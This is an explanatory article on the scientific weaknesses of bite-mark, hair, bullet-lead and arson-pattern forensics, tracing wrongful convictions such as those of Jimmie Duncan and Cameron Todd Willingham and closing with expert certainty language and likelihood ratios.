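The claim that human teeth are unique has the longest history in court. Decisions in Dentistry's *Researchers Question Validity Forensic Bite Mark Identification* (2016) reports that Saks and his coauthors reviewed 13 studies of the claim and found that none could support it. Dentists had often relied on a 1984 study led by Raymond Rawson, who measured the positions of front teeth in wax bites from several hundred people. He multiplied the numbers of positions each tooth could occupy and concluded that two people were extremely unlikely to share a pattern.

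That multiplication is valid only if the teeth vary independently. Suppose one person in ten has a twisted canine and one in ten has overlapping front teeth. If the two traits were unrelated, one person in 100 would have both. But a crowded jaw can cause both, so the true figure might be one in 15, and the error grows with every tooth added. Even proof that everyone's teeth are unique would not show that a bite mark can identify the biter, because two sets of teeth can differ by half a millimeter and still leave the same bruise.

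Skin is probably the worst of the three problems. It stretches by different amounts depending on the tissue underneath, as *Exploring the degrees of distortion in simulated human bite marks* (2019) explains, and a mark changes shape again if the body is in a different position when photographed than when bitten. Mary Bush, Peter Bush and colleagues at the State University of New York at Buffalo tested this by biting human cadavers with a single set of model teeth mounted on a clamp. In a 2009 paper, they reported 23 bites. No two had the same measurements, and some were badly distorted.

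Forensic dentists can fairly object that dead skin doesn't bruise or swell like living skin, but swelling, healing and a victim's struggling seem more likely to increase the distortion in a bite mark than to reduce it.

The third assumption is that trained examiners agree. Iain Pretty and Adam Freeman, both forensic dentists, tested this by sending photographs of 100 injuries to dentists certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology, the field's main certifying body. They asked three questions that come before identifying a biter: whether the photographs were good enough to support an opinion, whether the injury was a human bite, and whether the arches and individual tooth marks were distinct. On the first question, all 39 dentists who finished agreed about only four of the 100 injuries. After all three questions, at least 90 percent still agreed about only eight.

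The study could not show which dentists were right, because the correct answers were not known. Even so, when dentists disagree about whether an injury is a bite, some of them must be wrong, and the disagreement alone is enough to show that. A dentist who examined the body might do better than one working from photographs, but dentists often testify from photographs, as one did in the Duncan case described below.

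NIST, the federal measurement agency, published a draft review of bite-mark comparison in 2022 and finalized it the next year with minor changes. Its reviewers ran no experiments but drew on more than 400 sources, according to an *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions*. They found a lack of support for all three assumptions, and no consensus among practitioners on how to interpret the marks or improve the field. They also concluded that the evidence did not support using bite marks even to rule a suspect out, so limiting examiners to exclusions would not solve the problem.

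### How courts came to accept it

The first American appeal about a bite arose from a 1954 Texas burglary case, in which a firearms examiner compared a bitten piece of cheese from the scene with one that the suspect had bitten for the sheriff. The defense raised only procedural objections, so the court did not consider whether such comparisons worked. Saks and colleagues report that twenty years later another Texas court nevertheless relied on the decision to reject a defendant's complaint that bite-mark testing was unproven.

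Most forensic dentists were more cautious than the courts. Until 1974 they did not try to identify biters from marks on skin, because they thought it too difficult. *People v. Marx* (1975), a California murder case, was at first an exception. The victim had a deep bite on her nose, where the skin is tight over bone and cartilage. The three dentists who testified called the mark the clearest they had ever seen, and the defendant's teeth were unusual. Their leader, Gerry Vale, stressed that he and his colleagues had refused to give opinions in many other cases.

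The defense argued that the technique was new and that the field had not accepted it, which should have kept the evidence out under California's version of the Frye test. The appeals court said that X-rays, models and photographs were all established techniques, and that the dentists had merely applied them to a new problem. It also thought the test mattered less because jurors could look at the models and pictures for themselves. But jurors could see only that the teeth and the wound looked alike, not how many other people's teeth would have looked just as similar.

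The other objection relied on *People v. Collins* (1968), in which California's highest court had rejected an identification based on multiplying made-up probabilities. The appeals court replied that the dentists in *Marx* had given no numbers. Saks and colleagues argue that the dentists' reasoning followed the steps *Collins* prohibited, and that it survived because they left the speculative figures unstated. I find this the most troubling part of the decision, because it rewards an expert for hiding the weakest step.

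Later courts followed the precedent without the same caution. Dentists testified about faint bruises on softer skin, left by people with ordinary teeth.

Ray Krone's case shows how much weight such testimony could carry. In December 1991 someone stabbed Kim Ancona, a bartender in Phoenix, and left bite marks on her body. Police had Krone, a regular customer with crooked front teeth, bite into Styrofoam. Rawson, the dentist behind the 1984 study, told the jury that Krone's teeth matched the marks, and the court sentenced Krone to death.

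The Arizona Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1995 because prosecutors had given the defense a videotape of Rawson's comparison just before the trial, too late to prepare an answer. The ruling did not rest on any doubt about the method. A second jury heard the bite-mark evidence in 1996 and convicted Krone again. The judge had doubts about who the killer was and this time imposed a life sentence. In 2002 DNA from saliva on Ancona's clothing matched Kenneth Phillips, who was already in prison for a sex offense, and Krone went free after ten years.

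### Michael West and the Duncan case

Michael West, a Mississippi dentist, worked closely with Steven Hayne, a pathologist who claimed to perform up to 90 percent of the state's autopsies. Hayne would report possible bites on a body and call in West, who would link them to the suspect. ProPublica's *He was convicted based on allegedly fabricated bite mark analysis* (2025) reports that when a defense lawyer asked West how often he was wrong, he put his error rate at "something less than my savior, Jesus Christ."

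Their evidence helped convict Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer, each of murdering a three-year-old girl. At Brooks's trial, the defense questioned West briefly and did not object to his testifying as an expert, according to the appeal ruling on FindLaw. Saks and colleagues cite Brewer's case as one in which a court, pointing to West's identification, upheld a conviction after DNA testing had excluded the defendant. Both men went free in 2008, after DNA showed that Justin Albert Johnson had killed both girls. Other experts concluded that insects and crawfish had made the marks on the girl in Brewer's case.

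In a 2011 deposition, West said he no longer believed human bite marks were unique and that he would not call the method reliable enough for court. By then Jimmie Duncan had spent more than a decade on Louisiana's death row.

On December 18, 1993, Duncan was looking after his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter, Haley Oliveaux. He told West Monroe police that he had left her in the bath while he washed dishes and had come back to find her face down in the water. According to court filings, a coroner and child welfare workers who examined her noticed scratches and a faded bruise on her face but no bite marks. A detective also saw injuries that he thought might indicate sexual abuse. Police arrested Duncan for negligent homicide, which carried a maximum of five years in prison.

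The authorities sent Haley's body to Hayne in Jackson, Mississippi. That night he reported what he took to be bite marks and signs of sexual assault, and prosecutors raised the charge to first-degree murder. West filmed himself examining the body the next morning. A local dentist had taken impressions of Duncan's teeth, and the video shows West repeatedly pressing and dragging a mold of them across the child's face and arm. In KATC's *Man who spent decades on death row awaits Louisiana Supreme Court ruling*, a filmmaker who has seen the video says a mark appears on Haley's cheek where there was none before.

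West pressed a suspect's teeth into the skin, a technique he called direct comparison and said gave the most accurate results. The prosecutor's office has said that he was simply doing his job. Even if he was, the technique ruins the evidence because it alters whatever was there, so nobody can now check what Hayne saw the night before.

The jury at Duncan's 1998 trial never saw the video. West's certifying board had suspended him for overstating his credentials and misidentifying tooth marks, so prosecutors called another dentist, Neal Riesner. He testified from photographs taken at West's examination, and prosecutors did not show him the video. When the defense tried to play it for the jury, prosecutors objected that this would "drag Dr. West into the case." The judge admitted the bite-mark opinion but excluded the video, which was the best evidence against it. The judge's only stated reason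 was that nothing in the video pointed to Duncan's innocence.

Hayne told the jury that someone had bitten, raped and forcibly drowned Haley. A jailhouse informant said that Duncan had confessed. The defense had agreed with prosecutors not to present medical evidence that Duncan's later lawyers argue pointed to Haley having had a seizure caused by earlier head injuries. The jury convicted Duncan and sentenced him to death. The Louisiana Supreme Court upheld the verdict and described the bite marks as the "only direct link" between Duncan and the child's injuries.

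At a six-day hearing in 2024, Duncan's new lawyers played the video. Lowell Levine, a former president of the board that had suspended West, called it a fraud. Other defense experts testified that the autopsy was inadequate and the drowning accidental. The informant had already withdrawn his story. Judge Alvin Sharp threw out the conviction in April 2025, and Duncan left prison on bail late that year. District Attorney Steve Tew appealed. KATC's *Louisiana Supreme Court weighs death row conviction* reports that he argued a change in science is not new evidence.

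The Louisiana Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Duncan on June 29, 2026, applying a 2021 state law on factual innocence for the first time. Reutter's *Louisiana Supreme Court Announces Framework Governing Factual Innocence Claims* explains the law's two steps. A prisoner must first produce reliable new evidence that nobody could have found before the trial. The court then considers all the relevant evidence together, and the prisoner must show by clear and convincing proof that no rational juror would have convicted.

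Duncan passed the first step largely because a law professor, Tucker Carrington, testified about Hayne and West's working relationship, their financial incentives and their record in other cases. The court accepted that later research on bite marks might not count as new evidence by itself, but held that judges could weigh it at the second step. A prisoner convicted on a respected dentist's testimony, with no scandal to uncover, might therefore have a harder time getting a court to consider the same research.

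At the second step, the court found that the new evidence had undermined every part of the state's theory. It credited testimony that the angles in the video were physically impossible for a human bite. It also found the lack of blood significant, because every expert agreed that the attack the state described would have caused heavy bleeding.

Chief Justice John Weimer compared the bite-mark evidence to throwing accused witches into water to see whether they floated, but the court as a whole expressly declined to find that all bite-mark evidence is junk science. It relied instead on the trial judge's discretion to believe the defense's dentist. It also did not declare Duncan innocent in the ordinary sense, and the state can legally try him again. ProPublica's *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man* (2026) reports that Tew, who still says Duncan is guilty, has until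 June 2027 to decide whether to do so, although his term ends in January.

Nine other prisoners had already gone free after convictions that rested partly on inaccurate evidence from Hayne or West. Three of them had been on death row.

### The moratorium and the dentists' defense

In 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body that investigates complaints about forensic work, reviewed bite-mark comparison after the Innocence Project complained on behalf of a prisoner, Steven Chaney. It concluded that nobody had shown the method to be valid and recommended that courts stop admitting it until someone did. Saks and colleagues called this the nearest any state had come to a ban, though Texas judges remained free to admit the testimony.

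Eleven forensic dentists answered their critics in a 2018 journal editorial, *Epidermis and Enamel*. Zalman and Windell, who are hostile to the editorial, summarize its arguments in *The Bite Mark Dentists and the Counterattack on Forensic Science Reform*. The dentists said that wrongful convictions usually have several causes, that the worst testimony did not represent their profession, and that lawyers and judges are responsible for keeping out unreliable evidence. They also said their field had improved its standards and helped to free some innocent people. In passing, they suggested admitting bite-mark evidence only in unusual cases.

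Some of this is fair. An informant and a pathologist also helped convict Duncan, and West was not a typical dentist. Zalman and Windell think most such errors are honest mistakes. But that makes the method more worrying, because removing dishonest dentists would leave the honest ones using the same untested technique. The editorial's suggestion about unusual cases would return the field roughly to Vale's position in *Marx*, and someone would still need to show that dentists can recognize an exceptional bite. Zalman and Windell found no answer in the editorial to the scientific criticism of the method.

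### Hair under a microscope

A hair examiner uses a comparison microscope, which is two microscopes joined to show two hairs side by side. One hair comes from the crime scene, and the other comes from a few dozen pulled and combed from the suspect, because hairs from one head vary. The examiner compares their color, thickness, pigment distribution, outer scales, central core, and any dye or damage, then decides that the hairs are different or indistinguishable, or that no conclusion is possible.

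These observations are real, and a microscope can easily show that a blond hair did not come from a dark-haired suspect. A match is harder to interpret. If one person in five has hair that an examiner couldn't distinguish from the suspect's, a match is weak evidence, but if only one in 50,000 does, it is strong. Nobody had surveyed the population to find out, and a survey would have been difficult because examiners had no agreed way to classify features such as pigment patterns.

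Barry Gaudette, a Canadian police scientist, and the statistician E. S. Keeping made the best-known attempt to estimate how often hairs from different people match in 1974. They compared more than 360,000 pairs of hairs from 100 people and found nine pairs in which they couldn't tell the hairs apart. From this they estimated a chance of about 1 in 4,500 that a scalp hair would match the wrong person. But every pair came from two different people, and critics pointed out that an examiner who knows this has a reason to keep looking until they find a difference. In casework, the examiner often knows that the police already suspect someone, which pushes the examiner toward finding a match.

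Max Houck and Bruce Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of Microscopic and Mitochondrial DNA Hair Comparisons*, used a better check: mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child and which laboratories can recover from a hair shaft that has no root. They reviewed 170 hair examinations from FBI casework in which the laboratory had also tried this DNA test. Using microscopes, examiners had associated 80 of the hairs with a known person. For nine of those 80, or 11 percent, the DNA showed that the hair came from someone else.

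The 11 percent is the share of declared associations that were wrong, not a false-positive rate. The true share may be higher, because maternal relatives and some unrelated people share mitochondrial DNA, so the test can miss a wrong association. Houck and Budowle saw their results as a reason to use the two methods together. That was sensible for future cases, but it didn't help people convicted when microscopy was the only method available.

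### The FBI's review of its testimony

DNA testing also forced the FBI to review its past hair comparisons. Santae Tribble had spent decades in prison or on parole for a 1978 murder in Washington, D.C., after an FBI examiner linked him to a hair in a stocking mask. The prosecutor suggested to the jury that there might be one chance in ten million that the hair was someone else's. In 2012, DNA testing showed that none of the 13 hairs from the mask was Tribble's and that one came from a dog. Public defenders in Washington uncovered three such cases, including his, within a few years.

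The FBI and the Justice Department then agreed to review old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. They looked for three kinds of error in examiners' testimony:

- claiming that a hair came from one person and nobody else
- giving a probability, or implying one, that no data supported
- citing the number of hairs or cases the examiner had handled as a reason to trust the match

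The Justice Department and the FBI announced the first results of their review of microscopic hair comparison testimony in April 2015. Examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 (96 percent) of the 268 reviewed trials in which their testimony helped the prosecution. Twenty-six of 28 FBI examiners had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of these defendants had been executed, and five had died of other causes on death row.

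The 96 percent figure, which people often misread, measures how often examiners exaggerated, not how often they matched the wrong person, because the reviewers read transcripts and did not retest the hairs. If an examiner correctly linked a hair to a guilty man, then added that he had seen only two indistinguishable samples in 10,000 cases, his testimony would count as an error, but cautious testimony that an innocent man's hair was "consistent with" one from the scene might not. The review established that jurors had heard the evidence described as stronger than anyone could justify. It did not establish that any of these defendants was innocent, and in many of the trials there was other evidence of guilt.

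The results were also incomplete. The FBI had identified about 3,000 cases for possible review and had examined roughly 500 by then. The review did not cover testimony by the hundreds of state and local examiners the FBI had trained.

### Bullet lead

For decades the FBI also compared the chemistry of bullets. When a crime-scene bullet was too damaged to show marks from a gun, examiners measured traces of elements such as antimony and arsenic in its lead. If the amounts agreed with those in a suspect's cartridges, an examiner might testify that the bullets came from the same batch of lead, or even the same box.

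William Tobin, a retired FBI metallurgist, and other scientists began to challenge this inference publicly. The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review it, and a council committee reported in 2004 that the chemical measurements were sound. But the committee calculated that one uniform volume of molten lead could yield from 12,000 to 35 million small bullets, and nobody knew how manufacturers and shops had distributed them. Two matching bullets might well have come from different boxes in different homes.

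The FBI stopped its bullet-lead testing in September 2005. Because the FBI ran practically the only laboratory in the country that did the work, that one decision ended the practice. Bite-mark comparison would be harder to end because the testimony comes from dentists in private practice, whom any prosecutor can hire. Stopping new bullet-lead tests did not by itself help anyone convicted on the old ones, and the FBI began a serious search for affected cases only in 2007, after press investigations.

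### What exposed each method

DNA testing showed that particular bite-mark and hair identifications were wrong. Such testing was possible because biters often leave saliva and hairs contain DNA. Scientists and innocence organizations then asked why the identifications had been wrong. The challenge to bullet-lead comparison came instead from a former insider and a committee that the FBI had commissioned.

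Judges' rulings on admissibility did little to limit bite-mark evidence. Saks and colleagues found that, up to 2016, no American court had excluded bite-mark identification for failing the legal test for admissibility. One court barred West from testifying at a retrial in the 1990s, but that ruling concerned only one dentist. In 2016, the California Supreme Court overturned William Richards's murder conviction after a dentist withdrew his testimony, but it did not rule on bite-mark comparison in general.

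In 1995 Frank Seay, a federal judge in Oklahoma, reviewed the murder conviction of Ron Williamson, who had once come within days of execution. Seay ordered a new trial and held that the hair evidence was too unreliable to admit. The appeals court agreed that Williamson deserved a new trial because his lawyer had performed badly, but it rejected the ruling on hair, saying that Seay had used the wrong legal standard for reviewing a state conviction. His ruling therefore left no precedent for other judges to follow, although DNA testing confirmed his doubts in 1999 by showing that the hairs were not Williamson's.

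Bullet-lead comparison is a partial exception. In December 2003, while the National Research Council was still reviewing the method, a federal judge in Chicago let an FBI examiner describe the composition of some bullets but not say that they shared a source. The high courts of Maryland and Kentucky rejected the method in 2006, after the FBI had stopped using it.

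## Arson investigation and the Cameron Todd Willingham case

DNA testing exposed many false bite-mark and hair identifications, but it can't show whether a fire was an accident. In a stabbing case, the jury has to decide who committed the crime, but in an arson case it often has only an investigator's word that there was a crime at all.

### How investigators read a burned room

Until the 1990s, most American fire investigators learned the job from older colleagues. They searched the ruins for marks they associated with an accelerant, a liquid such as gasoline that an arsonist pours to spread a fire. According to a 1977 government report cited by Giannelli, these marks had received little or no scientific testing.

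| Mark | What investigators inferred | What tests and research showed |
|---|---|---|
| Pour patterns (puddle-shaped burns on a floor) | Someone poured a liquid there | Melting carpet, falling debris and radiant heat leave similar shapes |
| Low or deep burning | Fire rises, so a liquid must have carried it down | Heat from a fully burning room chars floors, while burning liquid alone goes out too soon to char them deeply |
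| Crazed glass (a web of fine cracks) | The fire heated the window unusually fast | The cracks form when water hits hot glass |
| Spalled concrete (a chipped or flaking surface) | An accelerant burned on it | Heat from any source can do this, partly by turning moisture in the concrete to steam |
| Several points of origin | Someone lit several fires | Radiant heat and falling debris can start separate patches |
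| Melted metal | Only an accelerant burns that hot | Wood and gasoline flames reach about the same temperature |

Research after a 1991 wildfire in Oakland, California, discredited the belief that crazed glass was a sign of arson. Investigators examined 50 burned houses and found crazed glass in a dozen of them, although nobody had poured accelerant there. In the laboratory, heating glass did not craze it, but spraying the hot glass with water did, which meant that firefighters had been causing the crazing with their hoses.

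### Flashover

Flashover explains most of the other marks. The heat of a fire in the open rises and escapes, but in a room, as Carpenter, Churchward and colleagues explain in *Report on the Peer Review of the Expert Testimony*, hot gas collects under the ceiling in a layer that grows deeper and hotter. At about 1,100 to 1,200 degrees Fahrenheit, the layer radiates enough heat downward to cause flashover, igniting almost everything exposed in the room, including the carpet. Flashover can happen within minutes.

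Flames then fill the room from floor to ceiling. From this point, air limits the fire more than fuel does, so the fire can burn hardest beside a door or window even if it started across the room. Synthetic carpet melts and burns in irregular pools. An investigator who arrives the next day may find puddle shapes, a charred floor and deep burning in several places, even if nobody used an accelerant.

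In the 1990s, researchers burned furnished rooms to test whether burn patterns were evidence of arson. Carpenter and colleagues cite a U.S. Fire Administration study finding that burn patterns on the floor were not a reliable sign of an accelerant once a room had passed flashover. In another set of tests, rooms ignited in the same way looked so different afterward that investigators could not use the patterns to tell arson from accident.

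### The test burns

In October 1990, a fire on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida, killed six people. Gerald Lewis, who escaped with his young son, said the boy had been playing with matches on the couch. Investigators found pour patterns and low burning, and prosecutors charged Lewis with murder.

Before the trial, prosecutors asked two fire experts, John Lentini and John DeHaan, to test Lewis's story. A nearly identical house nearby was due for demolition, so the team furnished it to match and lit the couch. The room reached flashover in under five minutes, much sooner than the experts had expected, and the fire left the marks that investigators had blamed on a poured liquid. Prosecutors dropped the charges. The test disproved the claim that only an accelerant could leave such marks, although a single fire can't show how often accidental fires leave them.

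In 2005, Steven Carman and other agents of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives tested investigators' ability to locate a fire's origin. At a training seminar in Las Vegas, they furnished two rooms as bedrooms, set a fire in each and let it burn for about two minutes after flashover. Fifty-three participants then examined the rooms and named the quadrant where they thought each fire had started. Three were right about the first room, and three different participants were right about the second.

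Random guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers for each room. The participants did worse because they mistook the area of heaviest burning, which was near the air supply, for the origin. In a real case, they could also have interviewed witnesses and examined the wiring, so the results don't give an error rate for casework. But the exercise tested the skill that investigators had claimed in court. That skill matters because an investigator who picks the wrong corner will look for an accidental cause there and probably won't find one.

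### NFPA 921 and the investigators who resisted it

The National Fire Protection Association, a nonprofit that writes fire safety codes, published a guide to fire investigation called NFPA 921 in 1992. The guide told investigators to collect data, form hypotheses about where and how a fire began, and test each one against all the evidence. If every hypothesis failed, they were to call the cause undetermined.

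The early editions kept some of the old beliefs. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 09.01* (2011) notes that the 1995 edition still said the lowest point of a V-shaped burn on a wall may often indicate the origin. Scientists now think the V shows only where something burned at some stage of the fire.

Giannelli quotes an expert who called investigators' first response to the guide "overwhelmingly negative." Many investigators had no scientific training, and accepting the guide meant doubting cases they had already closed. Until the late 1990s, the Texas fire marshal's regional offices had one copy each. In Michigan, Andrew Babick was tried over a fatal 1995 fire. Laboratory tests found no accelerant, but two prosecution experts said this did not affect their reading of the burn patterns. A dog handler said his dog was 1,000 times better than the laboratory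 at detecting accelerants. Babick received two life sentences.

In a 2013 survey of 586 public fire investigators, nearly 40 percent did not know that rapid cooling causes crazed glass, and 23 percent still thought that puddle-shaped burns indicated an accelerant.

### The fire in Corsicana

On December 23, 1991, a house fire in Corsicana, Texas, killed two-year-old Amber Willingham and her younger twin sisters. Their father, Cameron Todd Willingham, was at home with them and escaped. Prosecutors offered him a life sentence if he pleaded guilty, but he refused.

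The main expert at Willingham's trial in August 1992 was Manuel Vasquez, a deputy state fire marshal. Giannelli (2013) reports in *Junk Science and the Execution of an Innocent Man* that Vasquez claimed to have found twenty indicators of arson. Vasquez told the jury that fire goes up, so burning at floor level meant that someone had poured a liquid. He also said that the fire had three origins and that only an accelerant could have melted the aluminum door threshold, because wood fires do not exceed 800 degrees. According to Carpenter and colleagues, ordinary room fires average between 1,000 and 2,000 degrees, and this room had clearly passed flashover.

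Vasquez went well beyond fire analysis when he testified that Willingham had lied to him and had intended to kill the girls. He also said that he had investigated 1,200 to 1,500 fires and that nearly all were arson, but his office classified only about half of its fires as arson between 1980 and 2005. An investigator who seldom learns the true cause of a fire can call nearly every one arson for decades without discovering a mistake.

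The laboratory had tested about a dozen samples of debris. Only one, from near the front door, contained a chemical used in charcoal lighter fluid, and there had been a grill and a container of lighter fluid on the porch. The prosecutor argued that the rest of the accelerant had burned away.

There was other evidence against Willingham:

- Johnny Webb, a prisoner in the same jail, said that Willingham had confessed to him through a hole in a steel door. Webb later withdrew this story, then withdrew the withdrawal. In 2014 he said that he had lied in return for help from the prosecutor, John Jackson. Jackson denied any deal, and a civil jury cleared him of misconduct in 2017.
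- Neighbors said that Willingham had moved his car away from the flames and would not go back inside for the children. Their first statements were more sympathetic. One neighbor had called him hysterical, but suggested after investigators began to suspect him that he could have gone back in.
- Prosecutors had no convincing motive. Webb said that Willingham had set the fire to hide his wife's abuse of the children, but the autopsies did not support this.

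The defense called no fire expert. The jury convicted Willingham, and he was sentenced to death. The state's highest criminal court upheld the verdict in 1995, recounting the testimony that floors burn this way only if someone has used an accelerant.

### Hurst's report and the execution

In early 2004 Gerald Hurst, a chemist and fire expert, reviewed the case without pay. In a five-page report, he concluded that the arson testimony was invalid, although he thought it largely reflected what investigators had believed at the time. Willingham's lawyer sent the report to the parole board and Governor Rick Perry four days before the execution. The Innocence Project later obtained records showing that both offices had received it, but found no record that anyone had responded. The state's highest criminal court held that the report was not newly discovered evidence. Until 2013, Texas had no law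 specifically allowing prisoners to challenge convictions with new science.

Texas executed Willingham on February 17, 2004.

### The commission's inquiry

In 2006 the Innocence Project gave the new Texas Forensic Science Commission a review in which five fire experts, including Lentini, rejected every indicator the prosecution had used. The commission took up the case in 2008 and hired another fire scientist, Craig Beyler. His 2009 report was harsher than Hurst's. Beyler concluded that the investigators had not met the standards of 1980s textbooks or of the modern guide, and that neither standard could support a finding of arson.

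Two days before the commission was due to discuss the report, Perry replaced several of its members. The new chair, prosecutor John Bradley, canceled the meeting. He later drafted a report clearing the investigators of negligence, but the other commissioners, most of them scientists, refused to accept it. The fire marshal's office told the commission in 2010 that it stood by the original conclusions, a position the commission called untenable.

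The commission's final report, in April 2011, explained why the old indicators were unreliable and recommended that investigators follow NFPA 921. The commission made no finding of negligence because the fire marshal's office and the Corsicana fire department disputed its authority over old cases. That July, the state attorney general advised that the commission could not evaluate evidence tested or offered in court before its creation in 2005. The commission also had no power to decide whether Willingham was guilty. Vasquez had died, and some of the fire department's records no longer existed.

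When the inquiry closed in October 2011, the fire marshal's office agreed to review old arson cases. PBS's *Texas Arson Review Yields a Handful of Questionable Cases* reports that a later review identified 26 cases in which flawed science might have influenced the finding of arson.

### Those who still think he was guilty

Perry dismissed the experts' criticism and said the evidence showed Willingham was guilty. Others who believe he was guilty point to his behavior at the fire, his history of beating his wife, and the trace of lighter fluid. A 2010 draft report by the Texas Forensic Science Commission accepted the laboratory's finding of lighter fluid. One juror said she would have convicted him without the arson testimony because he had not tried to save the children. In 2009 his former wife said he had confessed to her before the execution, which contradicted her earlier accounts.

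Willingham admitted to his parents that he had lied about crawling into the girls' room because he did not want people to think him a coward. The admission is a reason to doubt his account, but it is poor evidence that he set the fire. People respond to fires in very different ways, and the grill explains the lighter fluid at least as well as arson does.

Willingham's supporters sometimes claim too much as well. In the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Says Faulty Arson Evidence Led to Execution*, Lentini said he was convinced Texas had executed an innocent man, and his panel stated flatly in its report that nobody had set the fire deliberately. But if a room that has passed flashover looks the same after arson as after an accident, its appearance can't rule out arson either. Beyler's conclusion that the cause was undetermined fits the evidence better, and it also means the prosecution never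 proved there had been a crime.

### Ernest Willis

Ernest Willis was on the same death row because of a 1986 fire in Iraan, Texas, that killed two women. As in Willingham's case, the investigators at his trial relied on floor patterns and low burning, and witnesses found his behavior suspicious.

A federal judge overturned Willis's conviction in August 2004, six months after Willingham's execution, partly because Willis's lawyers had done poor work and the state had given him antipsychotic drugs during the trial. The judge did not have to decide whether the fire science was sound. The district attorney, who had to decide whether to retry Willis, asked for a review of the evidence. Hurst reached much the same conclusions as he had in Willingham's case. The prosecutor dropped the case, and Willis went free that October after 17 years on death row.

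Carpenter and colleagues considered the fire testimony in the Willis and Willingham cases practically the same. Hurst's work helped Willis because Willis's case had been reopened over an unrelated legal error and a prosecutor was willing to read what Hurst wrote.

### Benfield and reasoning by elimination

The first serious court challenge to the old methods came in an insurance dispute, which fits the wider gap between civil and criminal cases. Janelle Benfield's insurer refused to pay for a fire at her Florida home, and its investigator said that someone had set it. He based this opinion largely on having found no accidental cause, and the trial judge excluded it as unscientific.

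In *Michigan Millers Mutual Insurance Corp. v. Benfield* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit upheld that ruling and held that *Daubert* applied to arson testimony. The International Association of Arson Investigators had filed a brief defending the testimony on the grounds that fire investigation was not scientific enough for the test to apply. *Kumho* ruled out that argument a year later. Giannelli still found later criminal cases in which investigators testified about pour patterns, spalled concrete and fires that burned unusually fast and hot.

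Investigators call the reasoning in *Benfield* "negative corpus." They rule out every accidental cause they can think of at the supposed origin, then conclude that someone lit the fire and took away the match or lighter. No evidence could count against that conclusion, because the missing match or lighter is part of the theory. Elimination is a normal part of science, but it works only if the list of possible causes is complete and the investigator has the right origin. The 2005 test burns suggest that investigators often get the origin wrong after flashover.

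NFPA 921 has rejected negative corpus since its 2011 edition, and under the guide in force in 2025 and 2026, investigators are supposed to report a fire's cause as undetermined when the evidence supports nothing more. It is less clear how many do so. The survey that found widespread mistakes about crazed glass is more than a decade old, and investigators have to follow the guide only where a state, an employer or a judge requires it.

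## How experts state certainty, and likelihood ratios

A fire investigator who reports a cause as undetermined claims no more than the evidence supports. Other forensic experts have often overstated their evidence, using a few stock phrases that courts accepted for decades. These phrases can mislead a jury about the strength of the evidence even when the method is sound and the examiner is careful.

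### What the stock phrases claim

An examiner who declares a "match" is saying that two items agree in the features that matter. To judge how strongly a match suggests a common source, a juror needs to know how often items from different sources agree equally well, and how often examiners declare matches by mistake. An examiner who identifies a source "to the exclusion of all others" is making a much stronger claim. To support it, researchers would have to show that no other shoe, gun or person in the world could have left the mark, and that the examiner had not made a mistake.

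No study could establish a "zero error rate," because even a test with no mistakes can't rule out a small error rate. Nobody has said how much certainty "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty" requires, so two experts could use the phrase for opinions of very different strength, and no data could show that either was wrong.

Judges have let juries hear such claims anyway. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* cites a 2006 appeal in which the First Circuit found no error in allowing testimony that shoeprint identification had a zero error rate. In 2013 a firearms examiner in Puerto Rico claimed to be 100 percent certain of a match, and the judge cited a "long-standing tradition" of letting qualified ballistics experts testify without restriction. Lawyers also favor experts who sound certain. In a survey the article quotes, 84 percent called adamancy an important consideration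 in choosing an expert.

### Testimony at the trials of innocent people

In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld (2009) studied the trials of people whom DNA testing later cleared. They identified 156 people whose trials had included forensic testimony for the prosecution, and obtained transcripts for 137. They called testimony invalid if the expert's conclusion misstated the data or had no data behind it, even if the laboratory work was sound. Prosecution experts gave invalid testimony in 82 of the 137 trials, or 60 percent.

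| What the expert did | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presented a result that showed nothing as incriminating | 48 | Gary Dotson's blood type |
| Explained away a result that favored the defendant | 23 | Blaming bacteria for a blood type that was neither the victim's nor the defendant's |
| Gave a wrong figure | 13 | Halving the share of people with a blood type because only men could be suspects |
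| Gave a figure with no data behind it | 5 | A "1 in 10,000" chance that hairs came from someone else |
| Used words that implied such a figure | 19 | Calling it "highly likely" that a hair was the defendant's |
| Said that the evidence came from the defendant | 6 | The bite marks in Ray Krone's case |

At Dotson's 1979 rape trial in Illinois, an analyst testified that both Dotson and the man who left the semen had type B blood, which 11 percent of white people have. But the victim was also type B, and the sample contained her fluids as well as the semen. All the type B material could have come from her, so the test could not exclude any man, and the correct figure for men who could have left the semen was 100 percent. A judge who convicted Willie Davidson without a jury mentioned that 42 percent of people shared Davidson's type, although the test in that case had the same flaw and could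 not have excluded any man.

Seventy-two analysts gave the invalid testimony, and 61 of them did so in only one of these trials, so a few bad analysts can't account for it. But the percentages don't show how often experts misstate evidence in ordinary cases, because every defendant in the sample was innocent and most had been convicted of rape in the 1980s. Garrett and Neufeld also classified the testimony themselves, and both had represented some of the exonerees, though they put the transcripts online for others to check. They found that defense lawyers rarely cross-examined the analysts about the invalid statements.

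### From Bayes' rule to the likelihood ratio

Many statisticians want experts to say how strongly the findings support one explanation over another, and to let the jury decide which is true. They recommend measuring this support with the likelihood ratio, which comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise a belief given new evidence.

Let H1 be the proposition that the suspect left a bloodstain, H2 the proposition that somebody else did, and E the laboratory's findings. P(H1 | E) means the probability of H1 given E. Bayes' rule says:

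P(H1 | E) = P(H1) × P(E | H1) ÷ P(E)

P(H2 | E) = P(H2) × P(E | H2) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(E) and leaves:

P(H1 | E) ÷ P(H2 | E) = (P(H1) ÷ P(H2)) × (P(E | H1) ÷ P(E | H2))

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the blood is the suspect's after the jury has heard the findings. The right side is the prior odds, from before the jury heard them, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 75 percent. The expert supplies only the likelihood ratio, because the prior odds depend on all the other evidence in the case.

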